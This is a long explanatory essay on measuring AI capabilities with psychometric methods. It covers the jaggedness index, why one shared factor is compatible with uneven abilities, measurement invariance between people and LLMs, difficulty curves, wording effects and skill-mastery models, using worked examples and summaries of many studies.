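The second and third changes didn't alter which boards the networks saw, so gaps in the training data can't be the only cause of uneven performance. A network may also fail to use something it has computed, or receive the right information in a form that is hard to use.

Training can also destroy an ability. Tsiokos gave networks that computed the sums perfectly a single training update aimed only at better predictions. Afterwards, they got 393, 5 and 518 of 1,555 test cases right. With a learning rate one-tenth as large, they still got at least 1,468 right. The part that computed the sums stayed perfect when Tsiokos prevented the prediction training from changing it. If something similar happens in LLMs, improving one skill could damage another, but the experiment involved only tiny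 networks and a single family of games. It also left some failures unexplained, even among networks that received the exact sums.

### Jagged by whose standard?

Morris and colleagues call jaggedness an "inherently anthropocentric concept". People are uneven too, and a model with the same strengths and weaknesses as people would count as smooth. Their measure makes this explicit. On each task, a model's score is its distance from the human average in human standard deviations:

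z = (model's score − human average) / human standard deviation

They limit extreme values, for example to between −3 and 3, and define the jaggedness index as the standard deviation of z across tasks. A model that is worse than people by the same amount on every task has an index of 0.

Their worked example uses two tests. On a mathematics competition, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.2, against a human average of 6.24 and a standard deviation of 3.5, which gives a z-score of 1.99. On the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, it scored 41%, against a human average of 64.2% and a standard deviation of 22.8 points, which gives a z-score of −1.02. Its index is 1.50. Gemini 3 Pro has z-scores of 2.29 and 0.47. Its lower index of 0.91 means its performance is more even, at least on these two tests.

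The result depends on whose scores serve as the baseline. Morris and colleagues describe the mathematics baseline as expert. Ordinary adults would score far lower, so using them as the baseline would raise both models' z-scores in mathematics and probably make both look more jagged.

The same formula works with AI models as the reference population. A person would then look very jagged, far below average at recalling facts and far above average at counting tangled loops. The measure shows that people and models have different profiles, but not that one is natural and the other distorted.

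The difference still matters in practice because most jobs were designed for people. Prunty and colleagues point out that employers look for the skills that distinguish one candidate from another and assume that every adult has the basic abilities those skills depend on. Employers can't assume this about an AI system.

Some unevenness also doesn't depend on a human standard. A model that gets a question right on one try and wrong on the next is unreliable whether or not people find the question easy. Tsiokos's networks applied a rule correctly to most boards but incorrectly to some next to a cutoff. The game's exact solution was enough to identify these errors.

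## How can test scores share one factor when abilities are so uneven?

The ADeLe Team finds it inconsistent to believe both that LLMs have only one to three underlying capabilities and that their capabilities are jagged. This objection seems right, because if one ability were behind every score, a system with a lot of it should do well at everything.

However, factor analysis looks at how test-takers differ from one another, while jaggedness compares each system's scores with an outside standard, usually people.

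### Three AI systems and three people

Suppose that three AI systems and three people take a knowledge exam and a test of visual puzzles. All the scores are invented.

| | Knowledge exam | Visual puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| System A | 40 | 5 |
| System B | 60 | 15 |
| System C | 80 | 25 |
| Person D | 20 | 80 |
| Person E | 40 | 90 |
| Person F | 60 | 100 |

The systems' abilities are very uneven. System B beats two of the three people on the exam and ties with the third, but its puzzle score is less than a fifth of the lowest human score. Yet scores on the two tests correlate perfectly among the systems, because every 20 extra points on the exam go with 10 extra points on the puzzles. One dimension accounts for all the differences between the three systems, and the same is true of the three people.

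If a researcher pooled all six, the correlation would be −0.33. Knowledge would seem to come at the expense of visual reasoning, although neither group has such a trade-off. The negative correlation comes entirely from the gap between the groups.

A correlation depends on how far each score is above or below the average for that test, so the average makes no difference. If all three systems lost another five points on the puzzles, the test scores would still correlate perfectly. The factor therefore doesn't reflect a weakness that all systems share.

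This largely answers the ADeLe Team's objection, because finding one factor doesn't mean that a system has only one capability. The objection still applies to anyone who treats the number of factors as the number of abilities.

The jaggedness index of Morris and colleagues, which measures scores in human standard deviations, makes the separation between unevenness and correlation clearer. The three people average 40 on the exam and 90 on the puzzles, with standard deviations of 20 and 10. System B is therefore 1 standard deviation above people on the exam and 7.5 below them on the puzzles. Without a cap on extreme values, A, B and C each have an index of 4.25. If A and C swap puzzle scores, the average index is still 4.25, but the correlation between the tests goes from 1 to −1.

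In real tests, too, models can keep their ranks even when their scores change. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) measured the cultural values of twenty models using scenarios with no right answer. The models kept roughly the same order across different roles, topics, languages and randomness settings, even when their scores shifted by more than 20% of the scale.

### Which kinds of unevenness fit a single factor?

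Test scores can share one factor even if all the models have the same weaknesses. All current LLMs could be far worse than people at visual puzzles and unable to form lasting memories, and still differ from one another along one dimension.

Unreliable answers are also compatible with a single shared factor. A system that sometimes gets an easy question wrong at random will lose a few points on a long benchmark, but these errors mostly average out and hardly change its rank. Much the same is true when systems fail on different questions of the same kind. An analysis of total scores would mostly miss these failures, though an analysis of single questions would detect them.

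Differences in what systems do well, such as Claude's relative strength on agent tasks, are hard to explain with a single factor. If one factor explained everything, every test would rank the systems in the same order, apart from chance errors.

The correlations indicate how common such reversals are. If scores on two tests follow bell curves and correlate at r, the chance that two randomly chosen test-takers swap places between the tests is

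1/2 − arcsin(r)/π

When the correlation between two tests is 0.79, the average in Zhu's data, two AI systems have a 21% chance of swapping places from one test to the other. At 0.50, a typical correlation for people, the chance is 33%. AI systems therefore have more even profiles relative to one another than people do. This is partly because samples of AI systems include very weak and very strong ones, which seldom swap places.

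Models' strengths also seem to differ only modestly between subjects within a single hard exam. Sharma and Nadela (2026), in *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset*, analysed 29 models' answers to the multiple-choice part of Humanity's Last Exam and found one dominant factor. After they accounted for it, questions from the same subject correlated hardly any more than questions from different subjects. In simulations, 29 models were enough to detect clearly distinct subject abilities. But the models' rankings varied between subjects somewhat more than one factor predicts, so small differences in strengths may remain.

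### Three grades of measurement invariance

Comparing a system's level with a person's requires more than a strong factor in each group. The test also has to relate to ability in the same way in both, which is the condition of measurement invariance. The relation for each test is

score = intercept + loading × ability + error

The intercept is the expected score of someone whose ability is zero on the chosen scale. Spearman's equation has no intercept because the average of every test is set to zero, which also removes any information about how high or low the original averages were.

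In its full form, invariance means that among test-takers of equal ability, the distribution of scores is the same in every group:

F(X | ξ, g) = F(X | ξ)

Here X is the score, ξ (xi) is the ability and g is the group. Psychologists usually check three levels of weaker conditions, each of which includes the levels before it.

| Grade | What must be the same in both groups | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
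| Configural | which tests load on which factors | saying that the abilities have the same structure |
| Metric | the loadings | comparing differences in ability within one group with those in the other |
| Scalar | the intercepts | comparing the groups' average abilities |

The invented example passes the first two grades and fails the third. Choose a scale on which one unit of ability is worth 20 points on the exam and 10 on the puzzles in both groups, and give System B an ability of zero. For the systems,

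exam = 60 + 20 × ability

puzzles = 15 + 10 × ability

Person F scored 60 on the exam, which implies an ability of zero and a puzzle score of 15. But F's actual puzzle score was 100, which implies an ability of 8.5 and an exam score of 230. No single ability fits both scores, so at least one test must have a different intercept for people.

Even under scalar invariance, a person and a system with the same total score can have different expected abilities. Sočan's *Beyond Scalar Invariance* shows that such comparisons also require the two groups to have equal average abilities and equally reliable scores. Every score contains some luck, so the best estimate of ability lies between the score and the group's average, and it is closer to the average when scores are less reliable. Suppose a test has a reliability of 0.8 and two test-takers both score 80. If one comes from a group that averages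 100 and the other from a group that averages 60, the best estimates are 84 and 76. With a reliability of 0.97, the median for the LLM tests in Ilić and Gignac's study, they would be 80.6 and 79.4. For long benchmarks, unequal intercepts are likely to matter much more than this effect.

### The case against giving AI systems human tests

Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, argue that researchers shouldn't interpret an AI system's score on a human test as a measure of a human trait. They compare the practice to putting a heart rate monitor on a robot arm, where a reading of zero wouldn't mean the robot was dead. Psychologists choose and calibrate test questions for a particular population, and nobody knows what the scores mean outside it until someone checks. Sühr and colleagues want researchers to test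 for invariance first and to develop new tests for traits on which AI systems differ.

The worked example is a personality item on which people rate how inventive they are. In a sample of 470 people, the item had a loading of 0.60 on open-mindedness, so that trait accounted for 36% of the variance in the answers. In 100 runs of GPT-4, the loading was 0.25, or 6% of the variance, which violates metric invariance, the requirement that loadings be equal across groups.

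The comparison is not quite fair, though, because a hundred runs of one model are more like one person answering a hundred times than like a hundred people. The runs differ mainly because the model picks its words partly at random, so the loading could be low even if some models are more open-minded than others. Sühr and colleagues accept that treating a model as a population is disputable, but add that other ways of creating variation, such as asking the model to play different characters, didn't produce invariance either.

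They also doubt that tests are invariant across AI models. The exam benchmark MMLU has 1,763 law questions and 303 chemistry questions, so an extra percentage point in law adds almost six times as much to the total as one in chemistry. Training a model on legal questions would raise its total, but it would be absurd to call it more generally intelligent.

Sühr and colleagues would keep benchmarks, which they accept can reliably rank models trained on the same data. For example, models kept their ranking on rebuilt versions of well-known image tests, even though their accuracy changed. But people and LLMs haven't learned from the same data, so a person's lead over a model on one test may disappear on another.

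### Most of the evidence is about personality

Several studies support Sühr and colleagues on personality. An earlier paper from the same group, *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023), found that factor loadings in LLMs' answers differed substantially from those in humans' answers. Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024), in *Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables*, gave two questionnaires to three LLMs and concluded that the human traits may not exist in them. *Personality Without Persons?* found that differences between models accounted for only 3% of the variance in scores, and that four of the five standard personality traits were almost indistinguishable.

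The largest of these studies, *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, explains how a false trait can arise. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) gave 56 LLMs 29 measures of personality and attitudes to risk. Personality questionnaires mix statements such as "I worry about things" with reversed ones such as "I keep my cool". An anxious person should agree with the first and disagree with the second, but a respondent who simply prefers high numbers will agree with both.

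Averages for the two kinds of statement should therefore correlate negatively if respondents differ mainly in the trait, and positively if they differ mainly in their preference for high or low numbers. For neuroticism, the correlation was −0.82 among 20,993 people and +0.68 among the LLMs. If ρ is this correlation, the bias accounts for a share

(1 + ρ) / 2

of the variance between respondents that isn't noise. That is 9% for people and 84% for LLMs. Across five personality traits, the range was 9 to 16% for people and 81 to 90% for LLMs.

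The bias can look just like a common factor. On measures with few or no reversed items, the LLMs' answers to different items had an average correlation of 0.61, which psychologists would normally take as good evidence of a single trait. The correlation was close to zero on measures with about equal numbers of reversed and non-reversed items. More capable models were less biased, but still more biased than the average person.

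Scores like these may also fail to predict behaviour. In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) gave 17 LLMs questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality designed for humans. The scores didn't match how the models wrote reference letters, recommended neighbourhoods or gave advice, and some correlated negatively with that behaviour.

It isn't clear how far the personality results apply to ability tests. A model that prefers option A gains little on an exam whose correct answers are spread evenly over the options. Ability tests also have right answers, and whether a proof is correct doesn't depend on who wrote it, so the results are a weaker argument against ability tests than against personality questionnaires. But two test-takers can give the same number of right answers for different reasons, so ability tests need invariance checks of their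 own.

### Do ability tests work the same way for people and chatbots?

In *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning*, Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues compared humans and chatbots on two exams. One was a 22-question chemistry test taken by 931 high school students. The other was the 40-question quantitative section of a university entrance exam, taken by more than 4,800 people. Six chatbots, two each from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, took both exams 20 times.

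A question has differential item functioning if people and chatbots of equal ability have different chances of answering it correctly. For each question, Zeinfeld and colleagues measured ability by the number of correct answers on the rest of the test, R. They then fitted

log-odds of a correct answer = β₀ + β₁R + β₂G + β₃RG

where G is 0 for students and 1 for chatbots. If β₃ is zero, β₂ gives one group a constant advantage, much like an unequal intercept. If β₃ isn't zero, the advantage changes with ability, much like an unequal loading.

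The method flagged 10 of the 22 chemistry questions and 10 of the 40 entrance exam questions. Some favoured the chatbots and others the students, and in about half of them the advantage changed with ability. Most of this was not visible in the average chemistry scores, which were 71% for students and 76% for chatbots. Chatbots led by 92% to 43% on a question about a series of changes to a solution, but students led by 78% to 37% on one about gas volumes.

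Two chemistry experts examined the flagged questions. Questions that favoured chatbots often had wrong answers designed to catch common student misconceptions, such as the idea that table salt consists of atoms rather than ions. Diagrams, subtle wording or long calculations tended to appear in the questions that favoured students.

To check for false alarms, Zeinfeld and colleagues replaced the chatbots with random students 50 times. The method then flagged nothing on the entrance exam and little on the chemistry test, apart from a few questions that poorly distinguished strong students from weak ones. One of the ten chemistry questions flagged in the chatbot comparison was of this kind. But the chatbot data came from repeated runs of six systems, while the random students were all different people, so some of the flagged differences may be quirks of those six systems. *LLMs as Math Examinees*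 proposes a similar analysis of 300 LLMs on TIMSS, an international mathematics assessment, which would largely solve this problem.

Even configural invariance is uncertain for ability tests. *CogBattery* (2026) compared the structure of cognitive task scores in 54 models and in several groups of people. On five tasks that 345 people had taken, a measure of how clearly the tasks formed groups was 0.158 for people and −0.022 for models. The uncertainty range for the difference of 0.180 was −0.102 to 0.371, which includes zero, so the structures might be the same. The models' scores had two dimensions, but the second was unstable when the mix of model families changed. Using different scores from the tasks left only one dimension.

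### An index with four axes

The Epoch Capabilities Index gives every model one number, and in September 2026 the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab published a version that also includes people. This version treats each of nine human tiers, from the average person to committees of experts, as a test-taker.

One number can't describe the capability of both people and AI models. In Epoch's formula, a test-taker with more capability has a higher predicted score on every benchmark. Science and engineering graduates scored 98% on the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI. On GPQA Diamond, highly skilled people from outside the relevant field scored 22%, slightly worse than guessing. Many models do much better than these people on GPQA and worse than the graduates on abstract puzzles, so their capability would have to be both higher and lower than people's. The Lab's one-axis index avoids this problem by leaving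 out eight benchmarks that people find easy.

The new version gives each test-taker four abilities. Each benchmark has a positive weight for each ability, and the weighted sum takes the place of the single capability in the formula. A strong ability can therefore make up for a weak one. The Lab also tried a version in which a benchmark requires all its abilities at once, as in process overlap theory, but the calculation never settled on an answer. It named the four axes after the benchmarks that define them most clearly:

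| Axis | Typical benchmarks | Best models compared with people |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | ARC-AGI, ARC-AGI-2 | probably above the average person, below experts |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | GPQA, FrontierMath | above every human tier |
| Agentic capabilities | Remote Labor Index, SWE-Bench Pro | about level with skilled generalists |
| Legacy question answering | OpenBookQA, BoolQ | unknown, because only older models took these tests |

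To compare the versions, the Lab left out some scores and summed the log probabilities that each version assigned to them. The total with four axes was about 1,000 higher than with one, with a standard error of 33, and about 191 higher than with three. The improvement over one axis is large, but it could come from differences between people and AI systems, differences among AI systems, or both. Only differences among AI systems would be evidence against a single factor in the studies of LLMs.

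In the invented example, one ability is enough to describe either the three systems or the three people alone, but describing all six takes two, one for the exam and one for the puzzles. With two abilities, both tests can have the same intercepts for everyone, so scalar invariance no longer fails. For its index, the Lab similarly assumes that each benchmark has the same weights and difficulty for people and AI systems once there are four abilities, but it doesn't test that assumption.

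The data are also very thin. Only 6% of the possible pairings of test-taker and benchmark have a score, and the average test-taker has about six scores from which to estimate four abilities. Some human figures come from tiny samples, such as three volunteers on one visual test.

Without further assumptions, repeated runs of the calculation produced two different sets of axes. The Lab therefore required experts to be at least as good as skilled generalists at everything. The runs still produced two sets of axes, so the Lab also assumed that each new model in a family would probably improve on the last. All ten runs then produced the same axes, but four placed the human tiers differently while fitting the scores equally well. In those four runs, the best models were still below the average person in fluid intelligence.

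## Do AI systems fail on the hardest questions first?

If a single ability determines whether a system succeeds, the system should pass the easy questions and fail the hard ones, apart from a few random mistakes. AI systems do usually make more mistakes on questions that people find harder. But a question's difficulty for people only loosely predicts whether a system will get it wrong, and some of the mistakes on easy questions are too regular to be random.

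### Success plotted against difficulty

An agent characteristic curve plots the share of questions one test-taker gets right against their difficulty. It is the counterpart of the curve in item response theory that plots success on one question against test-takers' ability.

*General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues, 2021) uses the curve to separate capability from generality. Capability is the area under the curve, and generality is how close the curve comes to a single step, where the system succeeds on everything up to some difficulty and fails on everything beyond it. A system can therefore be general without being very capable. *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* (Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo, 2018) gives the example of a pocket calculator, which is general at multiplication even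 though it fails when the numbers have too many digits. A calculator that could multiply only even numbers would not be general.

Suppose a test has ten levels of difficulty, which cover a scale from 0 to 10. One system passes every question in levels 1 to 5 and fails the rest. Another passes half of the questions at every level. Both score 50% and have a capability of 5. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues tell such systems apart by their spread:

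spread = √(2M − capability²)

M is the area under the curve with each point weighted by its difficulty, so success on harder questions adds more to it. For the first system, M is 12.5 and the spread is √(25 − 25) = 0. For the second, M is 25 and the spread is √(50 − 25) = 5. Generality is 1 divided by the spread, so it is infinite for the first system and 0.2 for the second.

Someone who knows only how hard a question is can predict whether the first system will pass it, but not whether the second will. The second system isn't necessarily guessing, because it might pass every question about numbers and fail every question about shapes. Someone who knew this could predict its results perfectly.

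Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, argue that researchers should evaluate AI systems by their generality instead of their intelligence. They point out that an average score can't distinguish a system that fails only trivial tasks from one that fails only the hardest. However, their own formula has a similar problem. It measures how far a system's successes lie from their average difficulty:

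spread² = ∫ (h − h̄)² ψ(h) dh

Here h is difficulty, ψ(h) is the share of questions the system passes at that difficulty, and h̄ is the average difficulty of its successes. The two formulas give quite different results:

| System passes | Capability | Spread, 2021 formula | Spread, 2025 formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| levels 1 to 5 only | 5 | 0 | 3.2 |
| half of every level | 5 | 5 | 6.5 |
| levels 6 to 10 only | 5 | 7.1 | 3.2 |
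| everything | 10 | 0 | 9.1 |

Under the 2025 formula, a system that passes only the hard half of the test is exactly as general as one that passes only the easy half, and a system that passes everything is the least general of the four. The 2021 formula avoids both results.

### Difficult for whom?

The shape of the curve depends on how researchers measure difficulty. They can use people's error rates, AI models' error rates, or a feature of the task itself, such as the number of digits to carry in an addition problem.

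If a question's difficulty is defined by how often the tested models fail it, those models must on average fail the hardest questions most. Such a scale can still show that one model is unusual, but it can't show that models in general fail questions that ought to be easy.

Rating difficulty by analysing the task itself avoids this circularity. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues compared how well 48 people and 12 computer programs could continue a series of letters. The researchers rated a series as harder if a computer would need a longer or slower program to produce it. Two of the programs, which looked for arithmetic patterns, were highly capable but less general than most people. They solved some hard series of that kind but failed simple series of other kinds. People weren't perfectly general either. In a maze test with 496 participants, about 13% tended to fail more on the easier mazes.

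But there is often more than one reasonable way to analyse a task. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues also examined 419 programs that sorted 150 iris flowers into species. They measured each flower's difficulty in two ways. One was the number of its ten closest matches that belonged to another species, and the other was the number of conditions a decision tree had to check to classify it. The programs that ranked as most general differed between the two measures.

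The questions that are hard for models also differ from those that are hard for people. *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that, in puzzles where solvers look for words that fit spelling constraints, models missed words such as "data" and "papa" more than 92% of the time, although people found them easy. The models' difficulty rankings of the puzzles correlated with one another at 0.46 on average, which was higher than any model's correlation with people.

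How much people and models differ in what they find difficult depends on the task. In *FriendBench* (2026), people and models judged how well two people knew each other. When both worked from audio, the pairs that people found difficult were mostly difficult for models too, but the link was weaker with video and only marginal with text. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026) reports no reliable link between the short written answers on which human markers disagreed and those that models marked wrongly, though human disagreement may reflect vague marking rules as much as difficulty.

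### From GPT-4 to reasoning models

The best-known study of mistakes on easy questions is *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024). It tested 32 models that are now old, released between 2020 and 2023 and including GPT-4. The tasks included additions, anagrams and science questions, and the study rated difficulty using people's estimates of how often people would fail.

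Models made more mistakes as difficulty rose, but they were reliably right at almost no level of difficulty. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on medium and hard questions. No model in Meta's LLaMA family reached 60% on the easiest questions. The clearest exception was science, where GPT-4 was almost perfect up to medium difficulty. Models trained to follow instructions were less likely than earlier models to avoid questions they couldn't answer, and more likely to give a plausible wrong answer.

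Reasoning models make far fewer mistakes, and how hard a question is for humans still partly predicts whether they miss it. In *KCSAT-ML*, Park, Kim and Kim (2026) used 339 mathematics questions from South Korea's university entrance exam, with error rates from hundreds of thousands of students. They tested models with and without extended reasoning, and GPT-5.1 scored 9% without it and 93% with it.

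Students' error rates explained 27% of the variation in model performance across questions when the models answered without reasoning, and 18% when they used it. The number of marks examiners had allotted to each question explained only 15% and 5%. Human difficulty is a useful guide, but it leaves most of the variation unexplained. Part of the reason is that the best models made few mistakes to predict. Gemini 3 Pro scored 99.4%, missing about two questions. The models also had to write short answers to some questions that had been multiple-choice for the students.

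For every 10-point rise in the students' error rate, the error rate of the leading models with reasoning rose by less than 4 points, while that of weaker models with reasoning rose by about 10. As models improve, their error rates seem to rise less with difficulty over the range that a school exam covers, so a question's difficulty for people is less useful for predicting whether a model will fail it.

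On the hardest questions, models succeed in a less consistent order than a single ability would suggest. At least 93% of students had failed each of 23 questions. With reasoning, the larger of two Qwen models solved six of these and the smaller solved nine, although the larger model did better on the whole exam (62% against 52%). Both models solved only four of the same questions. They would have shared about two if their successes had been unrelated. These numbers are too small to rule out chance, but the stronger model did not solve everything the weaker one could.

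Park and colleagues also report that reasoning can turn a right answer into a wrong one, which they call overthinking. On 204 easier questions, the larger Qwen model got 11 right without reasoning but wrong with it. But the model got only about 22 of the 339 questions right without reasoning, and some of those may have been lucky guesses.

Newer models can also solve questions that people get wrong. *The Shared Word* (2026), a study of Dutch word puzzles, compares models with three human judgments on each puzzle. Models generally did better on puzzles that more of the people had solved, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of the 43 puzzles on which all three human judgments were wrong. Even the best models still got a few percent of the easy questions wrong on Humanity's First Exam in November 2026.

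Models are poor at predicting which questions they will fail. In *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), models rated the difficulty of problems from a graduate economics exam. They could recognise the very hardest problems, but their other ratings were barely related to whether they answered correctly. Adding a piece of misleading information reduced accuracy most on problems they had rated easy, perhaps partly because they had answered more of those correctly before.

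A model may contain information about how difficult a question is even when it rates difficulty poorly. *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* (2025) reports that researchers could predict human difficulty ratings from models' internal activity. This became easier as reinforcement learning made the models better at mathematics.

### Mistakes that don't average out

Classical test theory treats a score as true ability plus random error. If a person misreads one question and makes a lucky guess on another, the effects tend to cancel out over a long test. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, argue that many AI errors don't cancel out because they depend systematically on how researchers run the test. They write a model's result on question i as

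φᵢ = θᵢ + s(xᵢ) + r(h) + g(c) + … + εᵢ

Here θᵢ is the model's underlying ability on the question. The next three terms are the effects of the wording (xᵢ), settings such as how randomly the model picks its words (h), and context such as earlier instructions (c). The dots stand for other systematic effects, and only εᵢ is random.

Zhou and colleagues give the example of a model that fails on "Add 3913 and 92" but succeeds on "3913 + 92 =". A longer test doesn't correct for this wording effect if all its questions are in a similar style. Suppose a model would get 70% right on average across all the ways people might naturally word the questions, but one benchmark's style lowers this to 60%. With a thousand questions, the model's score will probably be within 3 points of 60%, and adding more questions in the same style will only bring it closer to 60%.

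Jo and Wilson tested seven small open models on eight tasks, such as spotting sarcasm and choosing the longer of two words. They compared each model's accuracy on the original questions with its average over 20 rewordings, some of which also changed the order of the answers. The two figures differed by up to 15 percentage points. On a rhyming task, one Llama model scored lower with the original wording than its average over the rewordings, while a Qwen model and a Gemma model scored higher. On a task about judging causes, a smaller Qwen model beat a larger one with the original wording but had a lower average over the rewordings. The same happened with two Gemma models.

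The study also reports that a typical result on a single question was 10 to 50 points away from that question's average across wordings. This is weaker evidence that wording matters than the 15-point differences, which come from averages over many questions. The study seems to have used one answer per rewording, so each result was either 0% or 100%. If a model randomly got a question right half the time, each result would be 50 points away from the average even if the wording had no effect.

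Wording mattered less for stronger models. For GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, the differences were at most about 8 points on film recommendations and somewhat larger on graduate-level science questions. Both models are well behind today's best, and Jo and Wilson call this part of the work preliminary. Testing with reworded questions can't measure a model's true ability unless the rewordings are typical of how people would ask, and nobody knows the full range of natural wordings.

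People make systematic mistakes too. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026), participants answered everyday questions about cause and effect, then later answered some of the ones they had got wrong again. Their accuracy the first and second time correlated at 0.60, which is higher than inattention or guessing would produce. People and models also made similar mistakes when a single word was changed so that the right answer changed. Jo and Wilson's objection therefore applies to human tests as well, though probably less strongly.

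Different models can also make the same mistakes, and when they do, asking a second model is a poor way to check the first. *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics* reports that models from different companies gave identical wrong answers to the hardest questions, perhaps because their training data overlapped. In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026), which tested 12 models on common-sense traps, weaker open models had the most similar failures, while Claude Opus 4.7 had the most distinctive ones.

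### Questions that need every skill

Models that assume a single ability cannot easily explain why an AI system gets an easy question wrong and a hard one right. Skill-mastery models, which psychologists developed for educational tests, offer one explanation by replacing the single ability with a list of skills, each of which the test-taker either has or lacks.

In the version that Jo and Wilson use, a question requires every skill on its list. They give the example of 3 + 4 − 1, which requires both addition and subtraction. The chance of a correct answer is

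1 − s for a test-taker who has all the required skills

g for a test-taker who lacks any of them

where s is the chance of a slip and g is the chance of guessing correctly or finding a shortcut. If s is 5% and g is 20%, someone who can add and subtract gets the question right 95% of the time. Someone who can only add gets it right 20% of the time, the same as someone who can do neither. In another version of the model, any one of the listed skills is enough, as when a problem has several possible solutions.

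If answering a question requires every skill it involves, a system that lacks one elementary skill will fail all the questions that use that skill, even those people find easy, but may still pass much harder questions that don't. For example, a model that couldn't count objects in pictures might fail a child's puzzle and pass a university mathematics exam. Its success rate, plotted against difficulty for people, would be far from a single step, but anyone who knew which skill it lacked could predict its failures.

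It is hard to find out which skills a question needs. Jo and Wilson applied two skill models to the same answers and got markedly different scores for social reasoning. Under the first model, a poor result on film recommendations could only mean weak social reasoning. Under the second, it could also mean a lack of general knowledge, so the social reasoning scores were higher. Neither analysis could show which explanation was right. A question may also require different skills of an AI system than of a person.

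### Do abilities separate among the most able?

Spearman noticed that test scores correlated less among more able people. In one comparison, the average correlation was 0.78 in a group of low ability and 0.47 in a normal group. Psychologists call this Spearman's law of diminishing returns, after his analogy with economics. He suggested that the more general ability people have, the less they gain from having more. Another explanation, similar to process overlap theory, is that weak central processes limit everything a person does, while people without such weaknesses can be better at some skills than others.

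*AI Generality and Spearman's Law of Diminishing Returns* (Hernández-Orallo, 2019) reviews evidence that the law may be a statistical artefact. Arthur Jensen pointed out that scores often vary less in more able groups, which lowers correlations. This could explain all of the difference Spearman found between groups, since halving the spread of ability is enough to lower a correlation from 0.78 to 0.47. In a 1995 experiment, Gerard Fogarty and Lazar Stankov gave harder problems to the more able group and easier ones to the less able group. The more able group then had the higher correlations, which is the opposite of what the law predicts.

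Hernández-Orallo tested whether the law held for 23 programs from a 2015 video game competition, using 49 games with five levels each. Correlations were no lower among the better programs. But the average correlation for all the programs was only 0.11, so there was hardly any general factor that could have weakened.

A second experiment used 400 randomly generated programs in 256 tiny artificial worlds, where programs earned rewards for being surrounded by 1s. Scores had an average correlation of 0.13, apparently because programs that tended to produce 1s did well in most of the worlds. Hernández-Orallo then reversed the goal in half of the worlds and let the programs see their rewards, and the average correlation fell to 0.004. Again, there was no good evidence for the law.

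Hernández-Orallo suggests that AI might follow the opposite law, with correlations rising as systems become more capable, but considers the evidence too weak to tell. LLMs are far more capable than those game-playing programs, and their benchmark scores correlate far more strongly. That fits the suggestion, although LLMs also differ from the programs in many other ways.

Krakauer's finding that the general factor weakened between 2023 and 2024 looks more like Spearman's law, but it could also be explained by scores bunching near the top of the tests. A fairer test would copy Fogarty and Stankov's design, giving harder questions to stronger models and easier ones to weaker models so that scores varied about equally in both groups.

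## What does a high score say about tasks the test did not include?

A law graduate who passes the bar exam has shown that she can answer questions about law. Her clients will also expect her to remember what they told her last week, notice when a page is missing from a contract, and ask when an instruction is unclear, although the exam tests none of this.

A person's high exam score is reasonable evidence of ability on tasks the exam didn't include, for two reasons. Nearly everyone who gets as far as the exam has the basic skills, so examiners can leave them out. Abilities also correlate among people, so a candidate who does well will probably be better than most at related work that the exam doesn't cover.

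AI systems' scores on different tests correlate, as people's do, but we can't assume that a system with a high score has basic abilities. GPT-5, for instance, received full marks for mathematics and none for storing new memories, which would be a very rare combination in a person.

Suppose a job requires professional skill, which an exam measures, and five basic competences, and the work fails if any of the six fails. In this example, which uses invented numbers, a person has a 99% chance of managing each basic competence. Two AI systems match the person on four of them but remember earlier conversations, the fifth, only 30% of the time.

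| | Professional skill | All five basics | Whole job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 80% | 95% | 76% |
| System A | 95% | 29% | 27% |
| System B | 70% | 29% | 20% |

System A scores higher than the person on the exam but is far worse at the job. The exam scores still rank the two systems correctly, since System A is better than System B at both the exam and the job.

### Better than another system, or good enough?

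If nearly all existing tests have high loadings on a general factor, a new task probably has one too, so the more able system should do better on it. But that system may still not do the task well enough to be useful. The general level of scores on the new task depends on its intercept, which can't be estimated from the other tests and could be low enough for every system to fail.

Even the ranking is only a probability, and it depends on how far apart the systems are. If two tests correlate at 0.79, the average in Zhu's data, and scores follow bell curves, a gap of d standard deviations on the first test predicts a gap of 0.79d on the second, with a standard deviation of 0.87. The chance that the second test reverses the order is then:

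| Gap on the first test | Chance of reversal |
|---|---|
| none | 50% |
| 0.25 standard deviations | 41% |
| 1 standard deviation | 18% |
| 2 standard deviations | 3% |

A large lead on a benchmark is good evidence of a lead on other tasks, but a small one is weak evidence. The leading models of late 2026 are close together, and their order changes from test to test. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee put GPT-6 Astra two points ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 on the Epoch Capabilities Index but three points behind it on a version of the index for software engineering.

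Their successors, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, roughly tie on the index. The blogger thezvi writes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that Astra has a substantial lead on GDPx, a benchmark of 206 work tasks in 11 fields such as chip design, law and biology. But *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) calls Astra bad at software engineering.

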